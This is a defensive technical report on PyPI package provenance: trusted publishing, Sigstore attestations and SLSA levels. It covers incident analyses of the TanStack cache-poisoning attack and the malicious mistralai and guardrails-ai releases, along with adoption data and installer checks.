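PyPI has reduced what such a token can do. Since July 2026, it has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). Before that, an attacker could have added a malicious wheel to a version that people had trusted for years, and users who had pinned the version without recording checksums might have installed it. PyPI knew of no such attack. The limit applies equally to stolen tokens and hijacked workflows, but an attacker with either can still publish a new version, as attackers did at both Ultralytics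 and LiteLLM.

The other change makes the use of an old token easier to see. In November, PyPI (2026) added a security tab to its project pages, with warnings when the record of a release's origin is incomplete or differs from the project's history. One warning, "loss of provenance", would presumably appear if a project normally published with attestations and someone used a forgotten token to upload a release without them. But the warning is on PyPI's website, and people who install packages from the command line have little reason to look there first.

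## Signed build provenance: what it proves

Trusted publishing controls who can upload a file to PyPI, but someone who downloads a wheel can't tell from the file alone who built it or what went into it. A file's provenance is the record of where and how someone built it, and from what source. An attestation is a signed statement of part of that record. In May 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites, and those versions had valid provenance. The same wave of attacks reached two AI companies' packages on PyPI.

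### Checksums, signatures, attestations and provenance

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The file is identical to the one somebody calculated the checksum from | Who made the file |
| Publisher's signature | The holder of a particular private key signed the file | Whose key it is, and how they built the file |
| Publish attestation | A particular registered workflow published the file | Where the workflow got the file |
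| Build provenance | A particular build service made the file from a stated source with stated settings | Whether the source was harmless, and whether anything else got into the build |

A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make a second file with the same checksum. But an attacker who can replace a file on a server can often replace the checksum listed beside it too.

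PyPI used to accept signatures made with PGP, an older system in which each publisher keeps a private key. It stopped in May 2023, according to *PEP 740* (Woodruff, Tuesca and Ingram, 2024), the standard behind PyPI's attestations. Few uploads were signed, and investigators could not match most of the signatures to a public key or otherwise usefully check them. PyPI couldn't check them itself because it had no way to tell which key belonged to which project. A PGP signature also typically covered only a file's contents, so a correctly signed file could circulate under another name or version number.

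PyPI accepts two kinds of attestation and allows one of each per file. Projects that use the official GitHub publishing action get the publish attestation by default. According to PyPI, it identifies the trusted publisher a file came through and shows that the file was not uploaded another way, such as with a stored API token. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that maintainers who already use trusted publishing usually get it without changing anything. Its presence therefore doesn't show that they took special care over a release.

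A publish attestation does not establish that the workflow built the file. A workflow could download a wheel that somebody had made on a laptop, then upload it with a valid attestation. ONNX, which maintains a common format for machine learning models, tells users that verifying its attestations confirms that its build system "built and published" the file. If these are the default publish attestations, they support only the claim that the system published the file. Build provenance, the other kind of attestation, describes the build. PyPI says that attestations about what happened before or during a build are rarer because they need specialised build processes.

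### How keyless signing works

PyPI's attestations rely on Sigstore, a public signing service maintained by the Open Source Security Foundation. Its method is called keyless signing, although it does use keys. The name means that nobody has to store one. A release goes through these steps:

1. The release job asks GitHub for an identity token, as it does for trusted publishing.
2. The job creates a new pair of keys, a private one for making signatures and a public one for checking them. It sends the public key and the identity token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
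3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to the workflow's identity. It also enters the certificate in a public log.
4. The job signs its statement with the private key, which it can then throw away.
5. Rekor, a second public log, records the signature and the time.
6. The job uploads the file and its attestation to PyPI, which must reject the upload if the attestation fails its checks.

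The certificate expires soon after the release, but people can still check the signature years later because the log records when the signature was added. A verifier only has to confirm that the certificate was valid at that time.

The logs are designed so that their operators can't quietly rewrite them. Each log combines its entries into a Merkle tree, a tree of checksums with a single value at the top that depends on every entry. If the operator altered an old entry, the top value would no longer match the one that others had already seen. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the few checksums needed to recalculate the top value from that entry. The number needed grows very slowly with the size of the log, and 28 are enough for 150 million entries.

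A log cannot stop Fulcio from issuing a certificate to the wrong person, but it does leave a public record of the certificate. Somebody has to check the log for such certificates, ideally the project whose identity the certificate carries. PyPI compares this arrangement to the web, where browsers rely on certificate authorities to confirm which site they have reached. Maintainers no longer have a signing key that could be lost or stolen, but they and their users now depend on Sigstore and GitHub.

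### One attestation, field by field

*PyPI now supports digital attestations* (Willison, 2024) shows the attestation for an early release of Willison's package llm, a command-line tool for language models. The table shortens some of the values.

| Field | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | publish.yml in simonw/llm | The trusted publisher that PyPI recorded for the upload |
| Statement type | in-toto Statement, version 1 | The format, which comes from a general framework for signed statements about software |
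| Predicate type | PyPI publish attestation, version 1 | The kind of claim, in this case that a trusted publisher published the file |
| Subject name | llm-0.18a0-py3-none-any.whl | The file that the claim is about |
| Subject digest | A SHA-256 checksum beginning dde98995 | The exact contents of that file |
| Transparency entry | 148798240 | The signature's place in the public log |
| Certificate identity | publish.yml in simonw/llm, at the tag 0.18a0 | The workflow that signed |
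| Identity issuer | GitHub Actions | The service that confirmed the workflow's identity |
| Trigger | release | The event that started the workflow |
| Workflow commit | A commit beginning 041730d8 | The version of the repository in which the workflow ran |

The signed statement in a publish attestation contains only its type and the file's name and checksum. The details of the workflow come from the certificate.

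To verify the attestation, a program checks that the file's name and checksum match the statement, that the signature is valid under the public key in the certificate, and that a trusted authority issued the certificate. It also compares the workflow's identity with the expected one. PEP 740 makes checking the public log optional, but PyPI treats an attestation as verified only if there is proof that both the certificate and the signature are in Sigstore's logs.

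The program also needs to know which workflow to expect. If it gets this from PyPI, an attacker who controls PyPI could change both the file and the expected publisher. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that attestations don't reduce the need to trust the index, which could also omit them. ONNX's instructions partly avoid this problem by having users enter the name of the ONNX repository themselves.

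None of these fields lists the files that the job restored from a cache, the packages it installed during the build or the people who reviewed the code. The certificate identifies only the commit the workflow ran from, and the workflow can fetch its source from somewhere else, as LiteLLM's did in the October attack. Willison's description of attestations as linking packages to "the exact source code that was used to build" them therefore doesn't always hold.

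### The SLSA build levels

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a standard for judging how far people can rely on provenance. Its lowest build level only requires provenance to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs the provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing secrets. One build must not be able to poison a cache that another uses or otherwise influence a later build.

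*Mini Shai-Hulud: what SLSA can and cannot do* (SLSA, 2026), an analysis of the TanStack attack, distinguishes Level 2 from Level 3 by whom the user has to trust. At Level 2, users trust every developer who can influence the build, while at Level 3 they trust the build service. GitHub users can reach Level 3 by building in a shared, reusable workflow that individual developers don't write themselves, but this means trusting whoever controls that workflow.

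The build levels do not measure the quality of the source code. If a maintainer adds a credential stealer to a project and builds it on a perfectly isolated service, the resulting package can have Level 3 provenance.

### From valid provenance to "safe to install"

People who treat valid provenance as a sign that a package is safe are relying on five assumptions:

1. The signature is genuine.
2. The workflow named in the certificate is the project's real release workflow.
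3. Only code that the project approved entered the build.
4. The build was isolated, so outsiders could not alter it or use its identity.
5. The installer checked the provenance before installing the package.

The signature is usually the safest of these. To forge one, an attacker would have to break the cryptography, deceive Fulcio or obtain a false identity token from GitHub, and the public logs make the first two harder to hide. But PyPI describes a genuine signature as proof of access to an identity while the package was being built, so a thief with that access can make one too.

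Identifying the real workflow is harder, because anyone can create a GitHub repository and sign packages from it. A lookalike package can therefore have valid provenance. PyPI suggests remembering the first identity a user saw for a project and treating a change as a warning, but legitimate identities often change. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a study of release records in five registries, found that alerts for any change in the full signing identity would have flagged 75.8 percent of packages with at least two keyless-signed releases. The main reason is that certificates include the branch or tag, and many projects create a new tag for each release. A useful check has to ignore such differences, and a person still has to decide whether a move to another repository was legitimate.

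Build provenance can identify the source a package was built from but doesn't show that anyone approved it. SLSA's separate Source Track sets requirements for recording whether a branch was protected, whether a change got the required reviews and who was involved. An installer or company could refuse packages without those records. That check might have exposed the October attack on LiteLLM, in which the attacker changed the release repository without review. But review can miss hidden malicious code, and an approved dependency may itself be compromised. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing packages before use, points out that provenance covers where a package came from and how it was produced, and doesn't directly show how it will behave in a particular program.

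The isolation assumption fails on any build service that lets an outsider's job leave files for a release job. Level 3 is meant to prevent this, but a publish attestation on PyPI does not prove that the build met Level 3, or even that the workflow built the package. To know either, a user would have to find out how the project builds its releases.

Signed provenance protects users only if their installers require and check it, and often they don't. PEP 740 specifies how PyPI should accept and serve attestations, but does not require projects to provide them or installers to check them. An attacker with a stolen token can therefore upload a file without an attestation, as happened at Ultralytics. SLSA says Level 2 provenance protects against dependency confusion, since an impostor can't produce provenance from the genuine repository. That is true only for users whose installer rejects any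 package without provenance from the expected repository.

### TanStack: valid provenance on malicious packages

Tanner Linsley wrote TanStack's account of the attack, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. It describes a chain of weaknesses much like the one at Ultralytics. On the morning of 11 May 2026 (all times are UTC), an attacker opened a pull request from a fork. GitHub held the project's ordinary test workflow for approval, which nobody gave. But another workflow, which measured the size of the built libraries, used the pull_request_target trigger and ran the attacker's code without needing approval.

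That workflow's author had seen part of the danger and given the job read-only permissions. But such permissions don't prevent a job from writing to the cache, as Khan had shown two years earlier. At 11:29 the job saved a poisoned 1.1 GB cache entry under the name that the release workflow would look for. Two minutes later, the attacker removed all changes from the pull request and closed it.

The entry stayed in the cache for nearly eight hours. At about 19:15 a maintainer merged another contributor's harmless fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the poisoned files, and the attacker's code ran during the build. It searched the runner's memory for the workflow's identity token and used it to publish packages directly to npm. A second merge started another run with the same result. Between 19:20 and 19:26, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

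The attacker's code had also broken the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, and GitHub marked both runs as failed. npm had still received packages from the correct workflow. According to SLSA, the attacker also used the identity token to obtain a certificate from Fulcio and sign the packages. The attestations named TanStack's real repository, release workflow and main branch.

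Linsley writes that the publishing workflow "itself was not compromised". OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of TanStack's security advisory, states more accurately that nobody had modified the workflow. The workflow file was intact, but the attacker controlled code inside the machine that ran it.

When installed, the malicious versions stole cloud, GitHub and npm credentials and, like the npm worm in March, spread to other packages the victim maintained. SLSA counts more than 170 affected packages. The monitoring company Grafana Labs faced a ransom demand, but its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intruder had reached only the company's GitHub environment and no customer production systems.

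### Did provenance fail?

Provenance failed from a user's point of view, because people check it to learn whether a project really released a package. TanStack had not released these packages, yet a careful user who checked the signature, repository, workflow and branch would have found everything in order. These checks would also have passed for the first malicious Ultralytics releases. Several reports described the TanStack packages as having valid Level 3 attestations, so professional security writers also drew the wrong conclusion.

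SLSA defends provenance by distinguishing the attestations from the build service. The attestations accurately recorded which builder, repository and workflow the packages came from. npm's provenance meets Level 2, which does not require isolated builds, and the reports that called it Level 3 were wrong. A Level 3 service would have blocked the attack by preventing the pull request's job from poisoning the release job's cache.

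The SLSA project is defending its own standard, but its description of the levels is correct. The attestations had the Level 2 properties and, like those from Ultralytics in 2024, could help investigators find the affected build. The project also concedes that no stricter check of the attestations could have recovered from an attack inside the real workflow, and that SLSA does not cover the trigger mistake that began the attack. Santos-Grueiro's threat model likewise excludes attackers who control a project's workflow, because they can publish with the usual evidence.

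Provenance therefore worked as designed, but it guaranteed much less than many users believed. It is still useful, because an attacker with only a stolen npm token could not have produced these attestations. But a registry or project that presents provenance as a general sign of safety is partly responsible for the misunderstanding.

Level 3 would not prevent every attack either. Suppose a compromised tool, such as the Trivy scanner in March, runs inside a release job. An isolated signing service would keep its keys from the tool, but the tool could still alter the files before the service signed their provenance, so a malicious package would have accurate provenance. If the tool instead stole the upload credential and published separately, the package would lack Level 3 provenance, but this would protect only users whose installers required it.

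The failed runs were a better warning sign than the signatures. SLSA suggests an alert whenever a failed run publishes a package, which could have detected this attack within minutes. An outside researcher reported the attack about half an hour after the first malicious versions appeared, before TanStack noticed it. But Linsley considers the broken tests lucky, because a more careful attacker could have left them working. TanStack also wants a way to detect packages published from an unexpected step of a workflow. That check would be more general because it doesn't depend on the attacker breaking the tests.

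### What happened to Mistral AI's and Guardrails AI's packages

SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) reported on 12 May that the campaign had reached two PyPI packages, mistralai 2.4.6 and guardrails-ai 0.10.1. Guardrails-ai is a library for checking language model outputs. Both projects confirmed the malicious releases.

There is good evidence that the Guardrails and Mistral releases belong to the same campaign. Both downloaded a second program named transformers.pyz, which resembles the name of Hugging Face's library. The Guardrails release fetched it from a domain that imitated TanStack's name, and Mistral (2026) lists the same domain among the signs of infection. In OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), Google's open-source security team attributes the Mistral release to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attacks.

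Unlike TanStack's releases, however, these Python releases don't appear to have come through hijacked trusted publishing. Mistral traced its infection to the TanStack worm and a developer's device, and found no effect on its main infrastructure. Its compromised npm packages didn't work because they referred to a missing file, but the compromised PyPI package started a credential stealer whenever a program on Linux imported it. That package was available for about three hours. According to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), the repository has no tag, commit or workflow run for version 2.4.6, and the upload bypassed the project's normal trusted publishing process. The attacker probably took a PyPI token or account access from the developer's device.

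Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* relays Guardrails AI's explanation of the attack. An attacker stole an employee's GitHub token and used it to start workflows in several of the company's repositories. The workflows exposed deployment secrets, which the attacker used to publish the malicious version. Gurucul does not mention how the attacker got the token, so it may or may not have come from a machine infected through TanStack.

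These accounts conflict with that of Nesbitt, who attributed both releases to a poisoned cache and a stolen trusted publishing credential. The companies' accounts are more convincing because the companies had access to their own systems and logs. The missing workflow run also supports Mistral's account.

If earlier mistralai releases had provenance attestations and 2.4.6 did not, a check for that change could have stopped the installation, but it would have accepted TanStack's packages.

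The date in the Guardrails advisory can also mislead anyone checking their logs. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026) gives the upload time as about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May and lists people who installed the package that day as affected. In UTC, which most servers use for their logs, the upload was at about 01:00 on 12 May. Researchers found the malware within about two hours, so a search of UTC logs for 11 May alone would miss the whole incident.

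### Building the package a second time

An independent rebuilder builds the package again from the published source on separate machines. TanStack's poisoned cache would not have been on those machines. SLSA describes two ways to use the result. Users can install the rebuilder's copy instead of the original, or the rebuilder can compare the two and report any difference.

The comparison works best if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source, tools and instructions always produce exactly the same file. Any difference is then suspicious. A rebuild of TanStack's packages from the source named in their attestations would have lacked the attacker's 2.3 MB script. Rebuilding would also have exposed the first malicious Ultralytics releases, whose source was clean.

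Provenance makes rebuilding easier by identifying which source to use. Rebuilding tests whether that source produces the published file, which a publish attestation can't establish. Rebuilding does not help if the malicious code is in the source, or if both builds download the same compromised dependency.

Most builds are not reproducible without extra work. Compilers may put the date, a folder name or a temporary file name into their output, and a wheel records a time for each file it contains. For a small pure-Python package, developers can fix most of this by setting the times to a constant value and packing the files in a fixed order.

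GPU packages are much harder to verify by rebuilding. The rebuilder needs the same versions of the compiler, CUDA and many other libraries, and NVIDIA supplies some of that software only in compiled form. If one of those programs inserted malicious code, it would do so in both builds, and the files would still match. A single PyTorch release also includes dozens of very large wheels to rebuild. If two compiled libraries of several hundred megabytes differ, somebody has to work out whether the cause is a harmless compiler setting or an attack.

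Compiling GPU code does not require a GPU, so an independent rebuilder could rent ordinary machines. The rebuilder should not use the project's cache, however, because that would carry any poisoned files into the rebuild. Without the cache, a build of vLLM can take longer than PyPI took to block the malicious LiteLLM releases in March. A rebuild that slow would protect only users who waited for the result before installing.

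Comparing only the Python files with the repository would take much less work. Most of the attackers who compromised machine learning packages put their code in these files, and a program can compare them in seconds without compiling anything. Gurucul found that guardrails-ai 0.10.1 differed from the previous version only by about 15 extra lines in one file. This check would miss changes to compiled libraries, where attackers could hide their code if such checks became common.

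## Adoption of trusted publishing and attestations by machine learning projects

Provenance protects users only if the project can publish it, the release they want includes it, and something checks it before the package runs. By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 PyPI projects had set up trusted publishing, and 17 percent of that year's uploads included an attestation. But pip and uv do not appear to check attestations during an ordinary installation.

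### How many projects and how many files

PyPI (2025) gives totals for the year, and PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025) compares two months. Trail of Bits provides the count for November 2024. Mike Fiedler, PyPI's safety and security engineer, gave the newest figure at a conference in May 2026, according to bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Packaging Summit Recap*.

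| Date | Measure | Result | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Files uploaded by trusted publishing | about 10% | 241,000 files that month |
| November 2024 | Projects with a trusted publisher | 19,578 | all PyPI projects |
| October 2025 | Files uploaded by trusted publishing | over 25% | 377,000 files that month |
| All of 2025 | Files uploaded by trusted publishing | over 20% | more than 3.9 million files |
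| All of 2025 | Files with an attestation | 17% | more than 3.9 million files |
| End of 2025 | Projects with a trusted publisher | over 50,000 | all PyPI projects |
| May 2026 | Files uploaded by trusted publishing | about 30% | new uploads |

Between 6 and 8 percent of PyPI's projects had a trusted publisher at the end of 2025, judging by its totals for May 2025 and July 2026. The share of files is higher, probably because active projects are more likely to automate their releases and upload more files. A PyTorch release adds 28 files to the count, while a small library may add two.

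The number of files uploaded by the older methods grew from about 217,000 in February 2024 to roughly 280,000 in October 2025. The rise from 10 to 30 percent took more than two years according to PyPI's own figures, although the recap of Fiedler's talk describes it as "year over year".

Attestations lag behind trusted publishing because not every upload tool creates them. According to *Are we PEP 740 yet?*, a Trail of Bits site that tracks attestations on the 360 most-downloaded packages, the official GitHub publishing action creates them automatically from version 1.11.0 onward. Projects that use an older version or another upload tool may have to add a signing step.

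npm and crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, let a project with a trusted publisher refuse uploads that use a token. Santos-Grueiro found that 18 of 26 sampled Rust packages with a trusted publisher had done so, but lists no such setting for PyPI. At the May summit, attendees agreed that PyPI should warn the owners of unused tokens and then delete them. Some worried that this would break release jobs that people had set up years ago and forgotten.

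### A snapshot of machine learning packages

PyPI's page for each release shows whether its files were uploaded through a trusted publisher and whether they have attestations. The table draws on these pages, projects' own documents, and records of past attacks.

| Package | Evidence dates from | Trusted publishing | Attestations |
|---|---|---|---|
| vllm 0.33.0 | 3 November 2026 | No | None |
| scikit-learn 1.9.1 | September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
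| mistralai | May 2026 | Usual method, but not for the malicious 2.4.6 | Not reported |
| litellm 1.83.8 | April 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| onnx 1.20.1 | ONNX's instructions for this release | Yes | Yes |
| torch | Release policy, unchanged in version 2.6.0 | Probably not | Probably none |
| ultralytics 8.3.41 (malicious) | December 2024 | Yes | Yes |

The vLLM release consists of two large Linux wheels and a source archive, and PyPI lists no provenance for any of them. The files were uploaded with twine, the standard upload program. Twine doesn't explain the missing attestations, because PyPI records that LiteLLM 1.83.8, which has attestations, was also uploaded with it.

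LiteLLM's attestations name a workflow in a repository called project-releaser, not the one that holds LiteLLM's source code. Scikit-learn, a library of standard machine learning methods, has also moved its signing to a separate release repository. A user who checks for the main repository's name would therefore reject genuine files from both projects.

A project may also publish attestations for one release but not the next. LiteLLM adopted attestations after the March attack, but Santos-Grueiro counted 56 genuine releases within 90 days of that attack that lacked them even though an earlier release had them. The Ultralytics row shows that a "yes" in the table does not mean a package is safe.

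When PyPI announced attestations in November 2024, only 20 of the top 360 packages across all fields had them, according to the announcement on Python's discussion forum. Many of the others had not published a release since the feature arrived. The tracker lists those packages separately from packages that could have used attestations but didn't, and from packages whose hosting service couldn't produce them.

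### Why files lack attestations

Many machine learning users install files that PyPI's figures don't cover, such as the CUDA builds on PyTorch's own server. PyPI's torch page also directs owners of NVIDIA's small Jetson computers to wheels hosted elsewhere. An attestation applies to one exact file, so these users could not use one for a wheel on PyPI to verify a different build from another server.

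Other indexes could offer attestations too. A company that mirrors PyPI internally can keep the attestations if its software supports them. Pulp, open-source software for running a package index, can copy them from PyPI and serve them alongside the packages. It can also verify attestations signed with an organisation's own key, which PyPI's standard does not cover.

Conda is a separate package manager with its own package format and servers, popular in scientific computing because it handles software in many languages. At the May summit, Mahe Iram Khan of Anaconda described conda and pip as parallel ecosystems, not competing tools. A conda package of a library is a different file from the PyPI wheel, often built by different people, so the wheel's attestation does not cover it. According to bernat.tech, a security advisory about a PyPI package also doesn't automatically reach people who installed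 a conda version of the same code.

Some projects build on a service that PyPI doesn't accept as a trusted publisher. *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026) lists support for organisations' own GitLab and GitHub servers as in beta and support for CircleCI as under review. LiteLLM was building its releases on CircleCI when attackers stole its upload token in March, so it would have had to move its release job to another service before adopting trusted publishing.

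During the beta, PyPI's staff have to add each organisation's own GitLab server by hand. A company with another kind of private build system may find it more practical to keep using a token. Other projects may choose not to adopt trusted publishing because they share the concern, raised in the EuroPython talk description *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026), that it leaves little room for smaller build providers.

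PyTorch's lack of attestations is probably deliberate. PyPI's attestations require trusted publishing, which would let a GitHub workflow publish without the manual step that PyTorch requires for every release. With PyTorch's method, however, users can't tell from a torch wheel whether the project followed its release policy. If someone stole the upload credential, a malicious upload would look just like a normal one.

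### Why 40 percent is too high for PyPI as a whole

Santos-Grueiro's 2026 study found a much higher adoption rate. In the first three of its four samples, 40 percent of PyPI packages and 43 percent of npm packages had provenance on at least one release. The study also covers crates.io, Maven Central (for Java) and RubyGems (for Ruby), and its four samples contain 1,181 packages and about 75,600 releases from April 2024 to September 2026. On crates.io, 13 percent of packages had a public record of the workflow that published them, though not a signed attestation. Only 5.9 percent of RubyGems releases and 0.1 percent of Maven Central releases had signatures of the kind PyPI uses.

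The PyPI figure does not represent the whole registry because of how Santos-Grueiro selected packages. Each package needed at least four releases during the 29-month study. In the second sample, about half of the popular candidates met this condition, but only 13.7 percent of the random ones did. The first sample also favoured packages with very frequent, usually automated, releases, and about half the packages in the other samples came from lists of the most popular packages.

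In the later samples, signed releases were more common among popular PyPI packages than among randomly drawn ones. The published percentages work out to 58 of 120 popular packages (48 percent) and 30 of 117 random ones (26 percent). Even the random packages were unusually active. PyPI's own count of projects with trusted publishers is older but better represents PyPI as a whole, which includes hundreds of thousands of projects that rarely or never release anything new.

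A package can also count towards the 40 percent with only one attested release, whereas PyPI's 17 percent is a share of files. Neither figure is good evidence about the roughly 9.9 million releases already on PyPI, many of which predate attestations.

Most projects that start publishing provenance or attestations keep doing so. In the last three samples, 188 packages on the registries studied had published at least one stable release with either, and 19 of them later published a stable release without it. An installer could treat that change as a warning sign.

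### What happened when an installer refused weaker evidence

pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has offered such a check since November 2025. Users have to switch it on. The setting ranks a trusted publisher above provenance alone, and provenance above no evidence. pnpm then refuses any version with weaker evidence than an earlier version of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had enabled it.

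On 27 September 2026, Santos-Grueiro tested the setting on the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and 997 recently updated ones. pnpm refused 16 of the popular packages (1.6 percent) and 76 of the recently updated ones (7.6 percent). A week later, 9.2 percent of a new selection of recently updated packages failed.

In 83 of the 92 failures, pnpm rejected a dependency of the package the user had requested, not the package itself. All 92 failures came from 34 releases, and one old release of semver, a library for comparing version numbers, caused 29 of the failures. For machine learning packages with large dependency trees, one release without provenance could block many installations.

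The possible benefit depends on how many packages had evidence before an attack. Santos-Grueiro reviewed npm's malware advisories since April 2023 and found 1,654 existing packages that attackers had used to publish malware. Only 289 (17.5 percent) had earlier releases with provenance or a trusted publisher. For the rest, pnpm would have had no stronger evidence from earlier releases to compare with the malicious one.

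That percentage is very uncertain. Two large campaigns supplied about half of the 289 packages, and without those two the share falls to 9.3 percent. The range is 6.5 to 43.9 percent after allowing for the small number of campaigns. Wider adoption should raise the share, but it won't help when attackers use the project's own workflow. Attackers published 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that way, and the rule would have accepted all of them.

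Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen tokens or accounts, including attacks on three PyPI projects. An equivalent check on PyPI attestations would have flagged Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, the two versions uploaded with the leftover token. It would have missed all four malicious releases of LiteLLM and Telnyx in March, because neither project had published attestations before.

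Across the 12 attacks, pnpm's rule flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past the rule with the access they already had. For 13 of the 15, provenance from any repository the attacker controlled would have been enough, because pnpm checks only that provenance exists. The other two were releases of axios, a JavaScript library for web requests. In that attack, the attacker controlled the maintainer's account and could have registered a new trusted publisher.

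The other two are the Ultralytics releases. The attacker behind them had only an upload token, which isn't enough to add an attestation on PyPI, so the same kind of check may be harder to evade there than on npm. Still, a strict one-day waiting period would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases without any provenance check.

### When a security fix looks like a takeover

The semver release that caused so many failures, 6.3.1, was a legitimate security fix. In June 2023 the project fixed a flaw that let an attacker overload a program with crafted text, and published version 7.5.2 with provenance. Many programs still used the older 6.x series, so in July a maintainer backported the fix to that series and published 6.3.1 by hand, without provenance. pnpm now rejects 6.3.1 as a "possible package takeover".

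The suspicion is reasonable given the registry's records, because an attacker with a stolen token would also publish outside the usual workflow and leave no provenance. Attackers can also target an older release series, as happened with axios in March 2026. The maintainers had published version 0.30.3 by hand, and the attacker published 0.30.4 from the same account, both without provenance. The account's email address differed between the two releases because the attacker had changed it, but the attacker could have left it unchanged.

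One pnpm user suggested comparing each release only with others in its own series. That would let semver 6.3.1 through and remove up to 59 of the 92 failures. It would also let through the malicious axios 0.30.4 and two malicious versions of eslint-config-prettier, another JavaScript package. Users can instead tell pnpm to skip the check for releases over a certain age. Every release that blocked a popular package was at least 629 days old, so this removed all 16 failures involving popular packages in the test. But a new security fix published by hand would still fail the check, and users need new fixes most urgently.

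Exempting one exact version is safer than exempting a whole package. In Santos-Grueiro's sample, 994 repositories had exempted semver 6.3.1 by number, which covers no other version. Another 290 had exempted entire packages. Anyone who exempted all of axios after pnpm blocked 0.30.3 would also have let in the attacker's 0.30.4.

Maintainers can avoid the problem by using their normal workflow for old release series too. In April 2026 the developers of uuid, a library that generates identifiers, published a security fix for three older series. They used the trusted publisher for two and uploaded the third by hand, and pnpm blocked only the third. Five days later they released the fix for that series again through the workflow, and pnpm accepted it.

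Registries could also publish more about how packages are uploaded. npm can distinguish uploads made with a stored token from those made by a logged-in person, but its public records don't include this information. Santos-Grueiro recommends adding it. This would help distinguish a maintainer's manual fix from an upload made with a stolen token, but not from one made by an attacker who has taken over the whole account.

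### What pip and uv check

Pip and uv can compare a downloaded file with a checksum from the index or a lock file. To find out who published the file, they would also have to verify its attestation. The standard by Woodruff and colleagues doesn't require them to do so.

Recent work on the installers has focused on features other than checking attestations. InfoQ (2026) reported that the main additions in pip 26.1 were waiting periods and lock-file support. uv can upload attestations when a maintainer publishes a package. For checking them, the Python Developer Tooling Handbook directs readers to PyPI's website, its API or a separate library, pypi-attestations.

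ONNX gives its users a command that checks one wheel with that library. This is reasonable for a single important package but impractical for a full installation. Someone who installs vLLM would have to repeat the check for every package in its dependency tree, and vLLM itself has nothing to check.

A volunteer's script, *Verifies pypi-attestations in a build pipeline*, automatically checks the attestations for a set of packages before pip installs them. Its author warns that pip selects versions again when it runs, so it might install a file that the script never checked. Pip's newer lock-file support could help prevent this.

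Lock files can also preserve the evidence for later comparison. Brett Cannon, who wrote the standard for Python's pylock.toml lock files, explains in snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* that the file can record which publisher attested to each package. If an attacker uploaded a release directly to PyPI, the publisher's name would be missing from the updated lock file. A reviewer could notice this, or a company could write a check for it. But the format only stores the information, and a busy developer who accepts an automatic update to hundreds of lines could easily miss one missing name.

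Python's packaging developers have discussed several ways to check a package's provenance during installation. One proposal in *Ideas for client side package provenance checks* would let users name the expected publisher in the install request, for example by its web domain or organisation. The installer could then use attestations to check the publisher without having to trust the index. Users would still need a reliable source for the right name.

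Other participants in the same discussion considered a plugin for pip. A more general hook would let uv and other installers use the same checking code, but the developers would first have to agree on how every installer should call it. An installer that didn't support the hook would also have to stop the installation, since ignoring the hook would silently skip the check. Another suggestion was to add the necessary functions to Python itself, so that pip's developers wouldn't have to maintain them.

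A rule requiring an attestation for every file would have rejected 83 percent of the files uploaded to PyPI in 2025. Refusing a release only when it has weaker provenance evidence than the project's earlier releases would cause far less disruption. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, this rule would have flagged 98 of 10,013 stable PyPI releases. However, it could refuse dozens of genuine releases from a project with an irregular record, such as LiteLLM in the spring.

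An installer could also record which workflow signed a project's earlier releases and check new ones against it. Comparing the full signing identity would have raised at least one alert for 83.7 percent of the PyPI packages with two or more signed releases, mostly because the identity includes a version tag that changes with each release. Ignoring the branch or tag cuts that to 8.1 percent, which seems workable for an optional check. A company could require known publishers for packages that already have attestations, and rely on other protections for vLLM and PyTorch.

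## Pinned versions, waiting periods and malware detection

During an ordinary installation, neither pip nor uv checks who published a file, and such a check would have accepted the first malicious Ultralytics releases anyway. Users can keep installing versions they chose earlier, wait before accepting new ones, or rely on others to inspect new releases for malware. These defences can work even when a release comes from the project's real workflow.

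### Pins, lock files and cooldowns

Pinning a package means giving its exact version number in a project's list of requirements. This keeps out a malicious new release of that package but not of its dependencies. Someone who pins torch to 2.15.0 will still normally get the newest version of filelock, which torch depends on.

A lock file pins the whole dependency tree and records a checksum for each file. PyPI warns that the output of `pip freeze` is not a lock file, because it records versions without checksums. Checksums matter because pip treats different files with the same version number as interchangeable. According to Astral's *Resolution*, uv keeps the versions in an existing lock file until the user requests an upgrade or an incompatible version.

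Lock files suit finished applications better than libraries. If two libraries require different exact versions of a third, no installer can satisfy both, so library developers usually have to accept a range of versions.

A cooldown protects users when they choose a new version, which is when a lock file can't help. A lock file updated at 11:00 UTC on 24 March could have recorded the malicious LiteLLM 1.82.8 with a correct checksum. With a three-day cooldown, the installer would have chosen an older version.

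The table shows how each measure would have worked in past attacks, assuming that users had set their pins and lock files before an attack and didn't update them during it.

| Attack | Pinned version | Lock file with checksums | Three-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| False torchtriton, December 2022 | Unreliable, because the fake could use the same version number | Stops it | Stops it for about the first three of five days |
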